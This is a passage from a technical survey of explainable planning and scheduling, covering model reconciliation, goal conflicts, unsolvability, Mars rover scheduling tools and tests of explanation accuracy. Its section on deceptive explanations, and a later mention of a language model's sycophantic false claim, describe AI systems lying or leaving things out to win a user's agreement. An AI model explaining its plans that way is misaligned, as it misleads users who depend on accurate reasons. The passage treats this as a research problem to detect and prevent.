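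But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, they will expect a separate crouch action, and the plan will look wrong again. An explanation can avoid this by telling the user that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. It can leave out that moving requires a tucked arm, because the plan will still make sense if the user learns this later. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can invalidate it.

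All of this assumes that the plan is optimal in the planner's model. If a planner returns a plan with two trips for paint, no accurate correction to the user's model can make that plan optimal, because even the complete and correct model allows a better plan with one trip. The definition also assumes that the user can find the best plan in their own model, which is reasonable for a plan with three actions but hardly for one with thirty.

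If the user proposes a specific alternative, the program only needs to find corrections that make the planner's plan valid and give it a lower cost than that alternative. It doesn't have to compare the plan with every other one. Checking two given plans is easy, so this version suits planners that can't guarantee optimality. The user may then propose another alternative.

According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, people in studies that displayed planning problems on maps understood these explanations and considered them necessary. This supports the basic idea, at least for tasks that can be shown on a map. However, Sreedharan and colleagues mention a study in which people interpreted theoretically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer those about the effects of actions, so the size of an explanation is not all that matters.

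### Finding the smallest correction

The standard method searches through corrected versions of the user's model, trying each correction alone, then each pair, and so on. For each version, it finds an optimal plan and checks whether that plan is better than the planner's. If the models differ in 20 ways, there are over a million possible sets of corrections, and testing each set means solving a planning problem.

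In 2022, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* that the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The difficulty comes from combining two searches. The program must find a set of corrections under which no plan is better than its own, and even after guessing the right corrections, it must still rule out every better plan.

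*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) turns these two searches into a game. The first player chooses a limited number of corrections and carries out the planner's plan in the corrected model. The second player wins if that plan fails or if they find a shorter one. If the second player cannot win, the corrections are a valid explanation. An existing planner for such games can solve the problem directly.

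In a test on 100 problems with a 30-minute limit, both the game and the standard search solved all of them. The game was faster on problems with toy blocks, taking 1.5 seconds instead of 11 on the smallest. It was much slower on the largest air travel problems, taking about 330 seconds instead of 50. Sreedharan and Bercher think the standard search did well because the explanations were short, averaging between one and four corrections depending on the problem. The plans were also short, with at most 22 actions, so the results don't show that either method could handle plans with hundreds of actions.

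The test also included a method from a different line of work, which treats the two models as sets of logical statements. In the version that Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son introduced in 2019, an explanation is a set of statements that the user must add to their own for a certain conclusion to follow. For the painting problem, the conclusion would be that no plan costs less than 7, and the missing statement is that the tin is not in the shed. The user must also give up the belief that the tin is in the shed, because holding both would be a contradiction, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

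The advantage of using logic is that the conclusion does not have to be about a plan. Vasileiou and colleagues later extended the approach to planning with continuous quantities, and used hitting sets to speed it up for simple logic. Each time a set of statements is insufficient, the program finds a group of statements, at least one of which must be in any explanation. It then tries the smallest set that contains at least one statement from every group found so far. In Sreedharan and Bercher's test, this method solved 70 of the 100 problems and was slightly faster than the game on most of the block problems, but it failed on the largest rover and air travel problems.

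### Matching the user's level of detail

A user's understanding of the task may be correct but less detailed than the planner's model. The 2018 method that represents this understanding as a simplified version of the model is useful here. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey describes how the user's alternative can determine the level of detail, by having the program look for the simplest version of the model that can explain why the alternative fails.

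For the alternative plan GetPaint, PaintLadder, PaintCeiling in the original painting problem, the program can delete has-paint, tin-in-shed and both goals from the model, leaving only ladder-dry. That fact alone rules out the alternative, so the explanation doesn't have to mention where the paint comes from.

This is safe because deleting a fact only removes requirements. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one, so an alternative that fails in the simplified model must also fail in the full model. However, an alternative that works in the simplified model may still fail in the full one. If the program had deleted ladder-dry, for example, the alternative would appear to work, and the program would have to put that fact back.

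### Finding out what the user believes

Model reconciliation requires the user's model, which a planner normally has no access to. Krarup and colleagues' method doesn't need that model, because the user supplies the alternative and judges the result. However, the method doesn't identify which belief prompted the question or whether the user agreed with the plan in the end.

The user's behavior is one source of information about their model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe systems that learn a model from observed plans or track how a person's model drifts over time. The result is usually uncertain, so they represent it as a set of possible models with probabilities. Ten uncertain facts, each either true or false, produce 1,024 possible models.

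The program can then look for a set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every model the user might have. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conformant explanation. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the user thinks the tin is in the shed. Saying nothing would be enough only in the other 30 percent of cases, but mentioning that the shed is empty would work in every case. However, a conformant explanation may correct many mistakes the user never made.

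Asking the user what they believe can shorten the explanation. If the user says they know the shed is empty, the program can discard half of the 1,024 models and doesn't have to mention the tin. Asking is probably the most practical solution when the user is present, as long as the program asks only about beliefs that would change the explanation.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) does not use an explicit model of the user, so no one has to write down everything a person might believe. However, the 2020 survey warns that explanations of this kind may no longer be true, and may instead be whatever users find satisfying.

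The user may also be right. If somebody put the tin back in the shed this morning, the planner's model is out of date, and the program would "correct" a user who was not mistaken. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can explain only what is in its model, and that a fuller dialogue might have to change that model instead. The program could at least say "according to the task model, the tin is not in the shed", to prompt the user to check.

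### Explanations that deceive

The definition of model reconciliation allows only changes that agree with the planner's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* notes that without this rule, a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati later study such explanations formally in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, as a question about persuasion.

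A program could produce such lies without anyone designing it to deceive, because it looks for the smallest explanation and a lie can be smaller than the truth. Suppose the user thinks there are old tins of paint in both the shed and the cellar, but both places are empty. The honest explanation needs two corrections. A single false statement, that old paint won't stick to a ceiling, would also make the user accept the plan, so a search that allowed false statements would choose it.

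A developer who wants to prevent lies of this kind can easily do so with an ordinary program that compares each correction with the planner's model and rejects any that disagrees. Users can't make this check themselves because they can't see the model. Researchers are still studying the problem, and the 2026 program of the ICAPS workshop HAXP also includes *How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?* by Sheng, Bercher and Sreedharan.

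Omissions are harder to deal with. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for systems that work with people, says one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, because they may rely on false beliefs the user still holds. It mentions a similar argument about reasons that are reconstructed afterward and that the planner never used. That criticism seems too harsh for reconstructed causal links, which anyone can check against the plan, unless the program presents them as the planner's own reasoning.

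The objection that such explanations leave things out has more merit. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside relies on the old floor plan. The robot takes a route that the commander believes is blocked, and explains that this route is now open. That is enough to make its plan optimal in the commander's model. But the robot doesn't mention that rubble has blocked the route the commander expected it to take, so the commander might later send somebody that way.

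A monotonic explanation would not necessarily help, because monotonicity guarantees only that this plan will continue to make sense. In the painting problem, the correction about the tin is already monotonic, but it leaves the user thinking that GetPaint costs 4. They will accept the plan and set aside 6 for a job that costs 7. The program found this error when it compared the two models, so it could mention the correct price separately and say that it affects the bill but not the choice of plan.

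## Explaining what a plan or schedule leaves out

A planner may drop a goal, leave an activity out of a schedule, or return no plan. Causal links explain only what is in the plan, and planning again with the missing goal required may simply fail. Another approach is to identify which goals or constraints conflict.

### Minimal conflicts

Suppose a rover has 6 units of energy and three goals: a photograph that needs 3 units, a soil sample that needs 3, and an X-ray image that needs 4. The goals need 10 units in total, so the rover can't achieve them all, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to give up.

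A minimal conflict is a set of goals or constraints that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them would leave a set that some plan can satisfy. The rover has two:

- the photograph and the X-ray image, which need 7 units
- the soil sample and the X-ray image, which also need 7

The photograph and the soil sample together use exactly 6 units, so they don't conflict. All three goals together exceed the budget, but they are not a minimal conflict, because dropping the photograph leaves two goals that still conflict.

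Adding up energy works here only because the three goals share no actions. In the painting problem, if GetPaint costs 5 and every other action costs 1, painting either the ceiling or the ladder costs 6. Painting both costs 7, not 12, because one trip supplies all the paint. The two goals are a minimal conflict with a budget of 6 but not 7, and a program can determine this only by searching for plans.

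A minimal conflict can also contain only one goal. If the ladder is wet from the beginning, no plan achieves ceiling-painted, whatever other goals the owner gives up.

### Answering a question about a dropped goal

Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, uses minimal conflicts to explain why a plan does not achieve a particular goal. Oversubscription planning problems have more goals than the available time or resources allow. People often can't say in advance how much each goal matters to them, so Eifler's program lets them work in rounds. They select some goals, look at a plan that achieves them, ask about the goals it misses, and revise their selection.

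To answer a question about an omitted goal, the program takes every minimal conflict that consists of that goal and goals the current plan achieves. It then removes the omitted goal from each conflict. To achieve the omitted goal, the user has to give up at least one goal from each remaining set.

Suppose the rover's current plan includes the photograph and the soil sample, and the user asks about the X-ray image. The remaining sets are {photograph} and {soil sample}. The user must give up a goal from each, so adding the X-ray means dropping both the photograph and the soil sample. This is correct, because after the X-ray the rover has only 2 units left, too few for either.

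If one of the remaining sets is empty, the goal is impossible by itself, like the ceiling with a wet ladder. If there are no sets at all, the plan could include the goal without losing anything. The plan left it out because Eifler's planner tries to achieve only the goals the user selected, and achieves others only by accident.

A conflict between goals holds for every possible plan, whereas replanning for a suggested alternative yields one new plan that may differ from the old one in irrelevant ways. Goals can also describe how the rover should carry out the plan. For example, if a scientist prefers not to take two images in a row because this could overheat the camera, the program can treat that preference as a goal and report that it conflicts with taking a picture of the crater.

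Finding every minimal conflict may require testing many sets of goals. Ten goals have 1,024 subsets, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. However, the results of many tests make other tests unnecessary. If a plan achieves a set of goals, it also achieves every subset of them, and if no plan achieves a set, no plan achieves a larger set that contains it.

Eifler's program can start with all the goals and remove them one at a time, or start with none and add them. The rover's goals have eight possible subsets, of which the program tests five when removing goals and seven when adding them. Removing goals works well when the rover can achieve most of them together, because the search soon reaches large sets that succeed. The advantage of adding goals is that more tests succeed, and finding a plan is often easier than proving that none exists.

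Since these tests differ only in their goals, another version computes all reachable states once and checks each set of goals against them. Eifler found that the analysis scales about as well as oversubscription planning itself. The program can also run the analysis before the user arrives, so the answers are immediate.

Users may then ask why two goals conflict. To answer, Eifler's program relaxes the limits on resources or time and checks which conflicts disappear. With 7 units of energy instead of 6, the rover can achieve any two of its goals but not all three, so a single conflict among all three goals replaces the original two. With 10 units there are no conflicts. The program can therefore report that one more unit would let the rover achieve the X-ray goal and either of the others.

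### Eifler's user study

Eifler tested the explanations with crowdworkers in three domains: delivering packages, planning a family's afternoon, and operating a Mars rover. In each domain, about 50 people could ask questions and 50 could not, except that the family domain had 20 more in the question group. Every goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for finding an achievable set of goals with a high total. Neither the planner nor the explanation program had access to the point values, so they could not solve the task for the participants.

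People who could ask questions scored higher on average throughout the session in all three domains. The difference was statistically significant from beginning to end for the family's afternoon, and after 15 minutes for the deliveries. It was not significant for the rover, where people without explanations eventually caught up. Eifler suggests that the rover task was more complex and needed more experience with the tool.

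Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. They asked roughly one question per plan, and were more likely to ask when no plan could achieve the goals they had selected. When people who could not ask questions suggested useful explanations, 16 percent of their suggestions concerned conflicting goals, which is some evidence that people want this information without being prompted. Another 14 percent concerned the task model, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, which explanations of goal conflicts do not cover.

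The comparison probably makes the explanations look slightly more helpful than they were. Eifler excluded people in the question group who never asked a question, and removed 31 of its 139 members in total, compared with 5 of 92 in the other group. People who ignore a help button may also put less effort into the task, and similar people were not removed from the group without the button. The three results are also not independent, because about half of the participants took part in all three domains.

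### Asking in ordinary language

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues let people type their questions instead of choosing them from a menu. A language model sorts each question into one of six types and identifies the goals it mentions. An ordinary program then works out any conflicts and computes the answer, which the language model puts into words. The six types came from interviews at a manufacturing company and include "why not?", "can I have this too?" and "how can I get it?"

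The planner uses minimal corrections to answer questions about how to achieve a goal. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user could give up to make the rest achievable, with no goal given up unnecessarily. The rover has two: give up the X-ray image, or give up both the photograph and the soil sample. The planner can tell a user who asks how to get the X-ray that it would mean giving up the other two. The corrections contain the same information as the conflicts, but the user doesn't have to work out what to drop.

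Fouilhé and colleagues compared this system with a menu of questions and fixed templates for the answers. They gave 131 people up to 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts:

| Measure | Language model | Menu and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

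The scores were practically the same, but people who used the language model gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations made the task easier and helped them improve their plans. They asked half as many questions, but a question such as "can I add any other goals?" makes the program check every goal not yet selected. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 checks.

In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The menu group showed no such relationship. This may mean that curious people gain more from conversation, but people who were already doing well may also have asked more.

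People typed their own questions less often than they chose suggested ones, which made up 61.7 percent of the questions asked. The system offered suggestions because people in an early trial had struggled to think of questions. When the researchers reviewed 100 questions, they found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most mistakes led the system to request clarification unnecessarily or to answer without consulting the conflict program.

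Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the language model's summaries of the conflicts were accurate. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved but not the plan itself, so the study shows how people choose between goals but provides no evidence about whether they understood the plans.

### When there is no plan at all

A planner may return nothing even when a plan exists. This is a particular problem in hybrid systems, where a robot's discrete moves combine with continuous changes such as a draining battery, because no algorithm can settle every planning problem of this kind. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out that a failed search may therefore mean either that the problem has no solution or that the planner couldn't find one. An explainer has to establish which is true, at least for plans up to a certain length.

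Even a complete proof that no plan exists may not tell a person what went wrong. Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, look for the earliest point at which every possible plan gets stuck. Their method, which also appears in Sarwar's thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, works as follows:

1. Ignore the battery and other continuous quantities, and list every route from the start to the goal up to a maximum length.
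2. Find the longest sequence of places that all these routes visit in the same order. These places are waypoints that no plan can avoid.
3. Bring the continuous quantities back, and check whether each waypoint is reachable, in order.
4. Report the first one that is not.

In the main example, a rover on a grid of 25 cells has to collect soil from cell 1 and rock from cell 14, then drive to a base station in cell 25. Mountains and craters block many cells, so every route from the starting point, cell 11, passes through cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. The rover starts with 10 units of charge and uses 1 in an ordinary cell, 2 where it collects a sample, and 3 on a slope. It can reach cell 8 but not cell 13, so the program reports cell 13.

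This is more useful than "no plan exists", because an engineer can ignore everything after cell 13. But it shows only where plans fail. The engineer still has to work out that the battery is responsible, and whether to add charge or find a way around a slope. Giving the rover just enough charge to reach cell 13 might only move the failure to cell 14.

The method depends on bottlenecks. In two of the six kinds of problem that Sarwar and Ray tested, the routes had nothing in common except the start and the goal, so the explanation was only that the goal was unreachable, which the user already knew. Allowing longer routes can also remove waypoints. In one warehouse, raising the maximum from 12 moves to 17 reduced the waypoints from nine to three, counting the start and the goal.

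Listing all the routes also takes much more memory as the limit on moves rises. The rover has 3 routes with at most 12 moves and 34,361 with at most 20. The program still took under four seconds, but its memory use rose from 7.5 to 472 megabytes.

An earlier chapter of the thesis uses minimal conflicts instead. It follows possible routes through the system and looks for clashing constraints along them. This seems closer to what an engineer needs, since a constraint can express the battery's charge, while a waypoint only specifies a place.

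Waypoints can also explain why the painting problem has no solution when the ladder is wet and the planner must achieve both goals. Every plan would need ladder-dry to be true before PaintCeiling, and no action makes it true. "The ladder would have to be dry at some point, and nothing can dry it" is probably all the explanation a user needs.

### A scheduler that never changes its mind

The same questions arise with schedules. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains why an automated scheduler left an activity out. They built it for the team that operates NASA's Perseverance rover. Every activity the team submits is mandatory, so any omission needs an explanation.

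The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority and gives each one a time if it can. Unlike the iterative repair program ASPEN, it never moves or removes an activity once it has placed it. Backtracking would take too long on the rover, where the scheduler has only part of a processor that is about a thousand times slower than an ordinary computer's. The version on Earth could backtrack, but it uses the same algorithm so that the team can learn how the rover will behave.

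An activity may fail because of something the scheduler did much earlier, so Crosscheck looks for the earliest step that left no room for it. Suppose an activity fails after the scheduler has considered 16 others. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first eight and the failed activity. If the activity now fits, the step is among the last eight; otherwise, it is among the first eight. Crosscheck then keeps halving the remaining group in the same way. This method, called binary search, finds the step in four runs, whereas checking the steps one by one could take 16.

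Binary search works here because the scheduler never moves an activity it has placed, so the first eight activities stay in the same places however many follow. It also requires that adding activities never makes it possible to schedule the one that failed, which is not always true. For example, an activity may need the drill to be stowed, and either of two earlier activities might stow it. If a run included only one of these and that one failed, Crosscheck could identify the wrong step as the cause. It therefore ignores such a requirement until the run includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

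Once the team knows the step, they can rule out changes to any activity that the scheduler placed later. However, after they fix the problem at this step, a later activity may also block the failed one, and they would have to use Crosscheck again.

### Finding the constraints that clash

For each constraint on an activity, the scheduler computes the periods in which the activity could run from start to finish without violating it. It then looks for times that satisfy every constraint. If there are none, the scheduler leaves the activity out, and Crosscheck searches for the smallest set of constraints responsible.

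Suppose a two-hour activity must fall entirely between 10:00 and 14:00. It also needs the rover's arm, which is free from 8:00 to 11:00 and from 13:00 to 16:00.

| Constraint | Time available | Possible start times |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed period | 10:00–14:00 | 10:00–12:00 |
| Arm | 8:00–11:00 and 13:00–16:00 | 8:00–9:00 and 13:00–14:00 |
| Both | 10:00–11:00 and 13:00–14:00 | none |

The allowed period and the arm's availability each leave enough time for the activity on their own. Together they leave only two separate hours, and the activity needs two hours in a row, so the two constraints form a minimal conflict. The team could resolve it by letting the activity start at 9:00 or finish at 15:00, or by keeping the arm free until 12:00.

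Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. It stops at the first size for which it finds a clash, and reports every clash of that size. Three constraints can clash even if no two of them do. Suppose one constraint allows an activity to start at 8:00 or 9:00, another at 9:00 or 10:00, and a third at 8:00 or 10:00. Each pair allows one start time, but no start time satisfies all three.

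Constraints that are compatible in pairs can together rule out every start time only when the start times they allow have gaps. If each constraint allows one unbroken range and every pair of ranges overlaps, some time belongs to all of them. This may partly explain why conflicts stay small. With realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never saw a conflict with more than three constraints.

In the worst case, the constraints conflict only when all of them are taken together, and Crosscheck has to test every combination. This takes time proportional to *n*·2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of constraints. Crosscheck keeps *n* small by combining constraints of the same type before it starts. There are only seven types, so *n*·2ⁿ is at most 896. The older QuickXplain algorithm is more efficient, but Agrawal and colleagues note that this testing does not noticeably slow Crosscheck down.

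An activity that passes this test can still fail when the scheduler adds heating and decides when the rover should sleep. There might be too little energy, for example, or a heater might have to run when the rules forbid it. The scheduler then reports a reason for each time it tried, and Crosscheck displays all of these reasons.

Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities may combine to cause them. Crosscheck lists the activities up to a chosen time, ranked by energy use, so that the team can look for one to change. In the 2020 version, the list could include activities that had not contributed to the shortage. For example, if the battery was full at noon, the morning's activities could not have caused an afternoon shortage, but they were still listed.

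### Crosscheck in use

Before the landing, the rover's science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the planners could usually tell what to change just by reading the notes attached to a failed activity. Terms such as "valid intervals" confused people with no background in scheduling, and new users needed training to understand everything on the screen. This feedback is encouraging but informal, since the developers reported it themselves, without measurements or a comparison with another tool.

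By March 2021, the month after Perseverance landed, the ground scheduler, Copilot, was in daily use along with Crosscheck, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). However, Copilot's job was narrower than the one Crosscheck was designed to explain. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that Copilot received a plan whose activities already had fixed times, and added heating and periods of sleep.

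The team also used Crosscheck to understand the constraints on activities scheduled by hand. This makes sense because if the arm is busy during an activity's allowed period, the clash is the same whether a person or a program chose the time. The search for the earliest failed step is less relevant to schedules made by hand.

In April 2022, the onboard scheduler was still being brought into operation in stages. Its main purpose is to use the time left over when activities finish earlier than their cautious estimates. On an earlier Mars rover, activities had finished more than 20 percent early on average. In the first stage, the scheduler would keep activities mostly in their original order and let the rover sleep when they finished early. Later stages would let it add optional activities, and operators would then need to know why it had or hadn't added them.

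### Schedules as arguments

In *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018) explain a schedule without looking at how a solver produced it. They consider how to divide jobs among identical machines, or tasks among nurses, so that the last job or task finishes as early as possible.

Each possible assignment, such as "Ana does task 1", is an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they give the same task to different nurses. A schedule is a set of these arguments, and it is feasible if it passes two tests:

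- No argument in the set attacks another. If "Ana does task 1" and "Ben does task 1" are both in the set, the explanation is that two nurses have the same task.
- Some argument in the set attacks every argument outside it. If nobody does task 2, nothing attacks "Ana does task 2" or "Ben does task 2", and the explanation is that the task has no nurse.

Users can also fix some decisions in advance, for example that Ana gets no tasks because she is ill. A program can then point to any assignment that breaks this rule.

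Čyras and colleagues judge whether a schedule is efficient by checking whether moving one task, or swapping two, would let the last nurse finish earlier. Suppose Ana has tasks of three, three and two hours, and Ben has four hours of work. If the two-hour task moved to Ben, both would finish after six hours, two hours before Ana does now. This possible improvement explains why the schedule is not efficient.

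All these checks are fast, but an "efficient" schedule may not be optimal. Suppose Ana has two three-hour tasks and Ben has four one-hour tasks. Ana finishes after six hours, and no single move or swap improves on this. Yet if each nurse took one three-hour task and two one-hour tasks, both would finish after five. Čyras and colleagues accept this limitation because no known algorithm can always check quickly whether a schedule is optimal.

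*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) extends the approach to more realistic jobs. It adds the skills and instruments that a job requires, and two more efficiency measures that account for cost.

### Rejected satellite orders

*Why Not?*, the 2026 paper on satellite missions, deals with requests for images that a scheduler has rejected. The program requires the schedule to include the rejected request and runs the solver again. If a schedule exists, the program reports which other requests it would displace and how much value the mission would lose. If none exists, the program looks for a minimal conflict. For example, the satellite might have only one suitable pass over the target and no later chance to send the data to Earth.

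The program finds the conflict by removing each constraint in turn and putting it back only if the problem becomes solvable without it. The constraints left at the end form a minimal conflict.

This method is simple, but it finds only one conflict, and the order in which it removes goals determines which one. For the rover with three goals and 6 units of energy, removing the photograph first would reveal the conflict between the soil sample and the X-ray. A user who then gave up the soil sample would discover that the X-ray still didn't fit, because it also conflicts with the photograph.

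The satellite program deals with this by treating "what would have to change?" as a separate question. It looks for the smallest change that would make room for the request, such as accepting more cloud or adding a ground station contact, then solves the whole scheduling problem again to confirm that the change works. On a test problem, its explanations were the same whichever random seed the solver used. In 29 percent of cases, a comparison method that produced explanations separately from the solver gave the wrong cause.

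### The solver's own steps or a new analysis

Only Crosscheck relies heavily on how the original program made its decisions. The others analyze the task or the finished result afresh:

| Method | What it takes from the original program | What it does afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscheck, for energy and heating | the scheduler's reason for rejecting each time | nothing |
| Crosscheck, for clashing constraints | the possible times for each constraint | tests combinations of constraints |
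| Crosscheck, for the earliest failed step | the same algorithm and priorities | runs the scheduler on fewer activities |
| Eifler, and Fouilhé and colleagues | the goals that the current plan achieves | finds conflicts that hold for all plans |
| Sarwar and Ray | nothing | finds waypoints and tests whether they are reachable |
| *Why Not?* | the solver's constraints and the schedule | solves changed versions of the problem |
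| Čyras and colleagues | the finished schedule | checks assignments, moves and swaps |

The difference matters when a program leaves out something that would have fit. Suppose a drilling job needs the rover's arm for two hours at any time between 8:00 and 16:00, and a sampling job needs it from 8:00 to 10:00. If drilling has the higher priority and the scheduler places it at 8:00, sampling is left out, even though both jobs would fit if drilling started at 10:00.

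Crosscheck would explain the omission by correctly reporting that the sampling job's allowed period clashes with the arm. But a user could easily take this to mean that sampling is impossible and cancel the job, when giving it a higher priority than drilling would be enough. A search for minimal conflicts between the two jobs would find none, because drilling could start at 10:00. That result shows that both jobs are possible but doesn't explain why the scheduler omitted one.

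## Checking that explanations are accurate and useful

Accuracy and usefulness need separate tests, because an accurate explanation can mislead its reader and a false one can help. Crosscheck's report on the sampling job, for example, is accurate but might mislead. Somebody who believes that painters work from the top down to avoid drips has the wrong reason for the plan's order, but will still paint the ceiling before the ladder, as the plan requires.

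A program can test whether an explanation is accurate by rerunning the planner, altering the plan and looking things up in the task model, but testing whether the explanation is useful requires people.

### Replaying the repairs

To test a log, a program can go back to the nearly empty plan, apply only the surviving repairs, and check whether they produce the finished plan. The painting log has six of them:

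| Repair replayed | Flaws left afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | ceiling-painted and ladder-painted are open |
| 1: add PaintCeiling | ladder-painted is open; PaintCeiling needs has-paint and ladder-dry |
| 2: add PaintLadder | PaintCeiling needs has-paint and ladder-dry; PaintLadder needs has-paint |
| 3: link ladder-dry from Start | both jobs need has-paint; PaintLadder threatens ladder-dry |
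| 4: put PaintLadder after PaintCeiling | both jobs need has-paint |
| 7: add GetPaint | PaintLadder needs has-paint |
| 8: link has-paint from GetPaint | none |

The result is the plan GetPaint, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder, which has no flaws, so the log passes. A plan built by decomposition must also contain no abstract tasks and be a refinement of the initial plan. *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) includes both conditions in its definition of a solution.

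The program should both compare the final sequence with the original and check for flaws. If entry 3 were missing from the log, the other five repairs would still put the three actions in the right order. Only the check for flaws would reveal that nothing in the record supports PaintCeiling's precondition that the ladder be dry.

A replay cannot test the "reason" field, because it would produce the same plan if someone changed the reason at entry 4 from "only repair" to "painters work from the top down". It also skips the dead branch, so the answer about the old tin needs a separate check that applies repairs 1 to 5, then confirms that tin-in-shed is false at the start and that no action makes it true.

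A successful replay does not prove that the planner worked the way the log describes. If a language model wrote the log afterwards, the replay shows only that the repairs in the log would lead to the plan.

The wording also needs a separate check. Before a replay, "Use the leftover paint on the ladder" would be converted to the link in entry 8. That conversion would remove the false suggestion about leftovers, so the replay would not detect it.

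### Removing an action

A program can test an explanation's claim that an action is necessary by deleting the action and running the rest of the plan to see whether it still works. It can test a claim that two actions must happen in a particular order by swapping them.

| Change to the plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| remove GetPaint | PaintCeiling cannot start, because has-paint is false |
| remove PaintCeiling | the plan runs, but ceiling-painted is false at the end |
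| remove PaintLadder | the plan runs, but ladder-painted is false at the end |
| swap PaintCeiling and PaintLadder | PaintCeiling cannot start, because ladder-dry is false |

When removing an action makes the plan fail, the program should compare the cause of the failure with the reason given in the explanation. Suppose the explanation for GetPaint were that it keeps the ladder dry. Removing GetPaint would still break the plan, but the missing fact would be has-paint, so the explanation gives the wrong reason.

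The checking program should also continue after the first failure. Without GetPaint, PaintCeiling fails immediately, and a program that stopped there would never test whether PaintLadder also needs the paint.

This test catches some errors that the 2012 proofs allow, such as a proof for an unnecessary action. But removing one action at a time gives the wrong answer when either of two actions can replace the other. The plan with two trips for paint still works if the program removes only one of them, so the test would reject the true claim that the jobs require a trip for paint. The program would have to remove both trips to confirm the claim.

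The test is also poor at checking an action's purpose. In the earlier example, a robot serves the only coke in the fridge and then refills the fridge. If the program removes ServeCoke, RefillFridge fails because the fridge is not empty. The absurd explanation that the robot serves the coke in order to empty the fridge therefore passes the test.

### Changing a fact

The two tests above leave the task alone. A third changes a fact that the explanation cites and runs the planner again, to see whether that fact really affected the planner's choice. Here is what the painting planner would return, assuming it again tries OpenOldTin first when it has to add a source of paint:

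| Reason in the explanation | Change to the task | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| the tin is not in the shed | make tin-in-shed true at the start | OpenOldTin, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder |
| there is no paint to hand | make has-paint true at the start | PaintCeiling, PaintLadder |
| painting the ladder makes it wet | delete this effect of PaintLadder | GetPaint, then the two jobs in either order |
| the ladder is dry at the start | make ladder-dry false at the start | none |

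All four reasons pass. But a reason can be correct even if the plan stays the same. With the tin in the shed, VHPOP's heuristic would score both sources of paint at 5, and the planner could easily pick GetPaint again. Even so, the missing tin had ruled out OpenOldTin. A fairer test of that reason would require OpenOldTin and check whether a plan now exists.

The test can also fail when there are two sufficient reasons. If the tin were missing and its paint had also dried up, correcting either fact alone would not change the plan. Random choices cause the opposite problem, because the plan may change for reasons unrelated to the fact. The tester should fix the random seed or first run the unchanged problem several times to see how much the plans vary.

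Changing some facts that the explanation leaves out is also a useful check. If a higher price for paint made the planner put the ladder first, the explanation of the order would be incomplete. A change that makes no difference can itself become an explanation, such as "even if paint cost twice as much, the ceiling would still come first." In his keynote abstract for the 2026 explainable planning workshop at ICAPS, Mark Keane calls these "even if" explanations semi-factuals and warns that people can find them counterintuitive and may need a further explanation.

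As with validations, a fact that the tester changes while someone is carrying out the plan can make a difference only if later steps still rely on it. Wetting the ladder after the ceiling is done would prove nothing. Bercher and colleagues' home theater assistant uses the same check to decide whether a broken HDMI cable requires a change of plan.

If the planner is a language model, the tester should make the change and run the model again rather than ask the model what it would do. In a summary of research on this question, Mayne reports that language models cannot correctly identify which changes would alter their own decisions. Prompting the models to work through possible changes made almost no difference.

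Some explanations can be checked without rerunning the planner. For example, a program could have exposed GPT-4o's false claim about the programming course by moving the course to semester 3 and checking the prerequisites. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the error to sycophancy, the reluctance of language models to contradict a user. Questions that wrongly assume there is a reason for a choice in the plan are therefore a good test of any explainer that uses a language model.

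### Tasks that measure understanding

A useful explanation lets people do something that they could not do as well with the plan alone. Three tasks would suit the painting plan:

- Predict the next action: after GetPaint, what comes next?
- Spot a faulty plan: would GetPaint, PaintLadder, PaintCeiling work?
- Answer a why-question: why does the plan include GetPaint?

These tests are reasonable, but a reader can pass them without understanding the plan. Someone who believes the story about drips will pass the first two, and anyone can pass the third by copying a sentence from the explanation.

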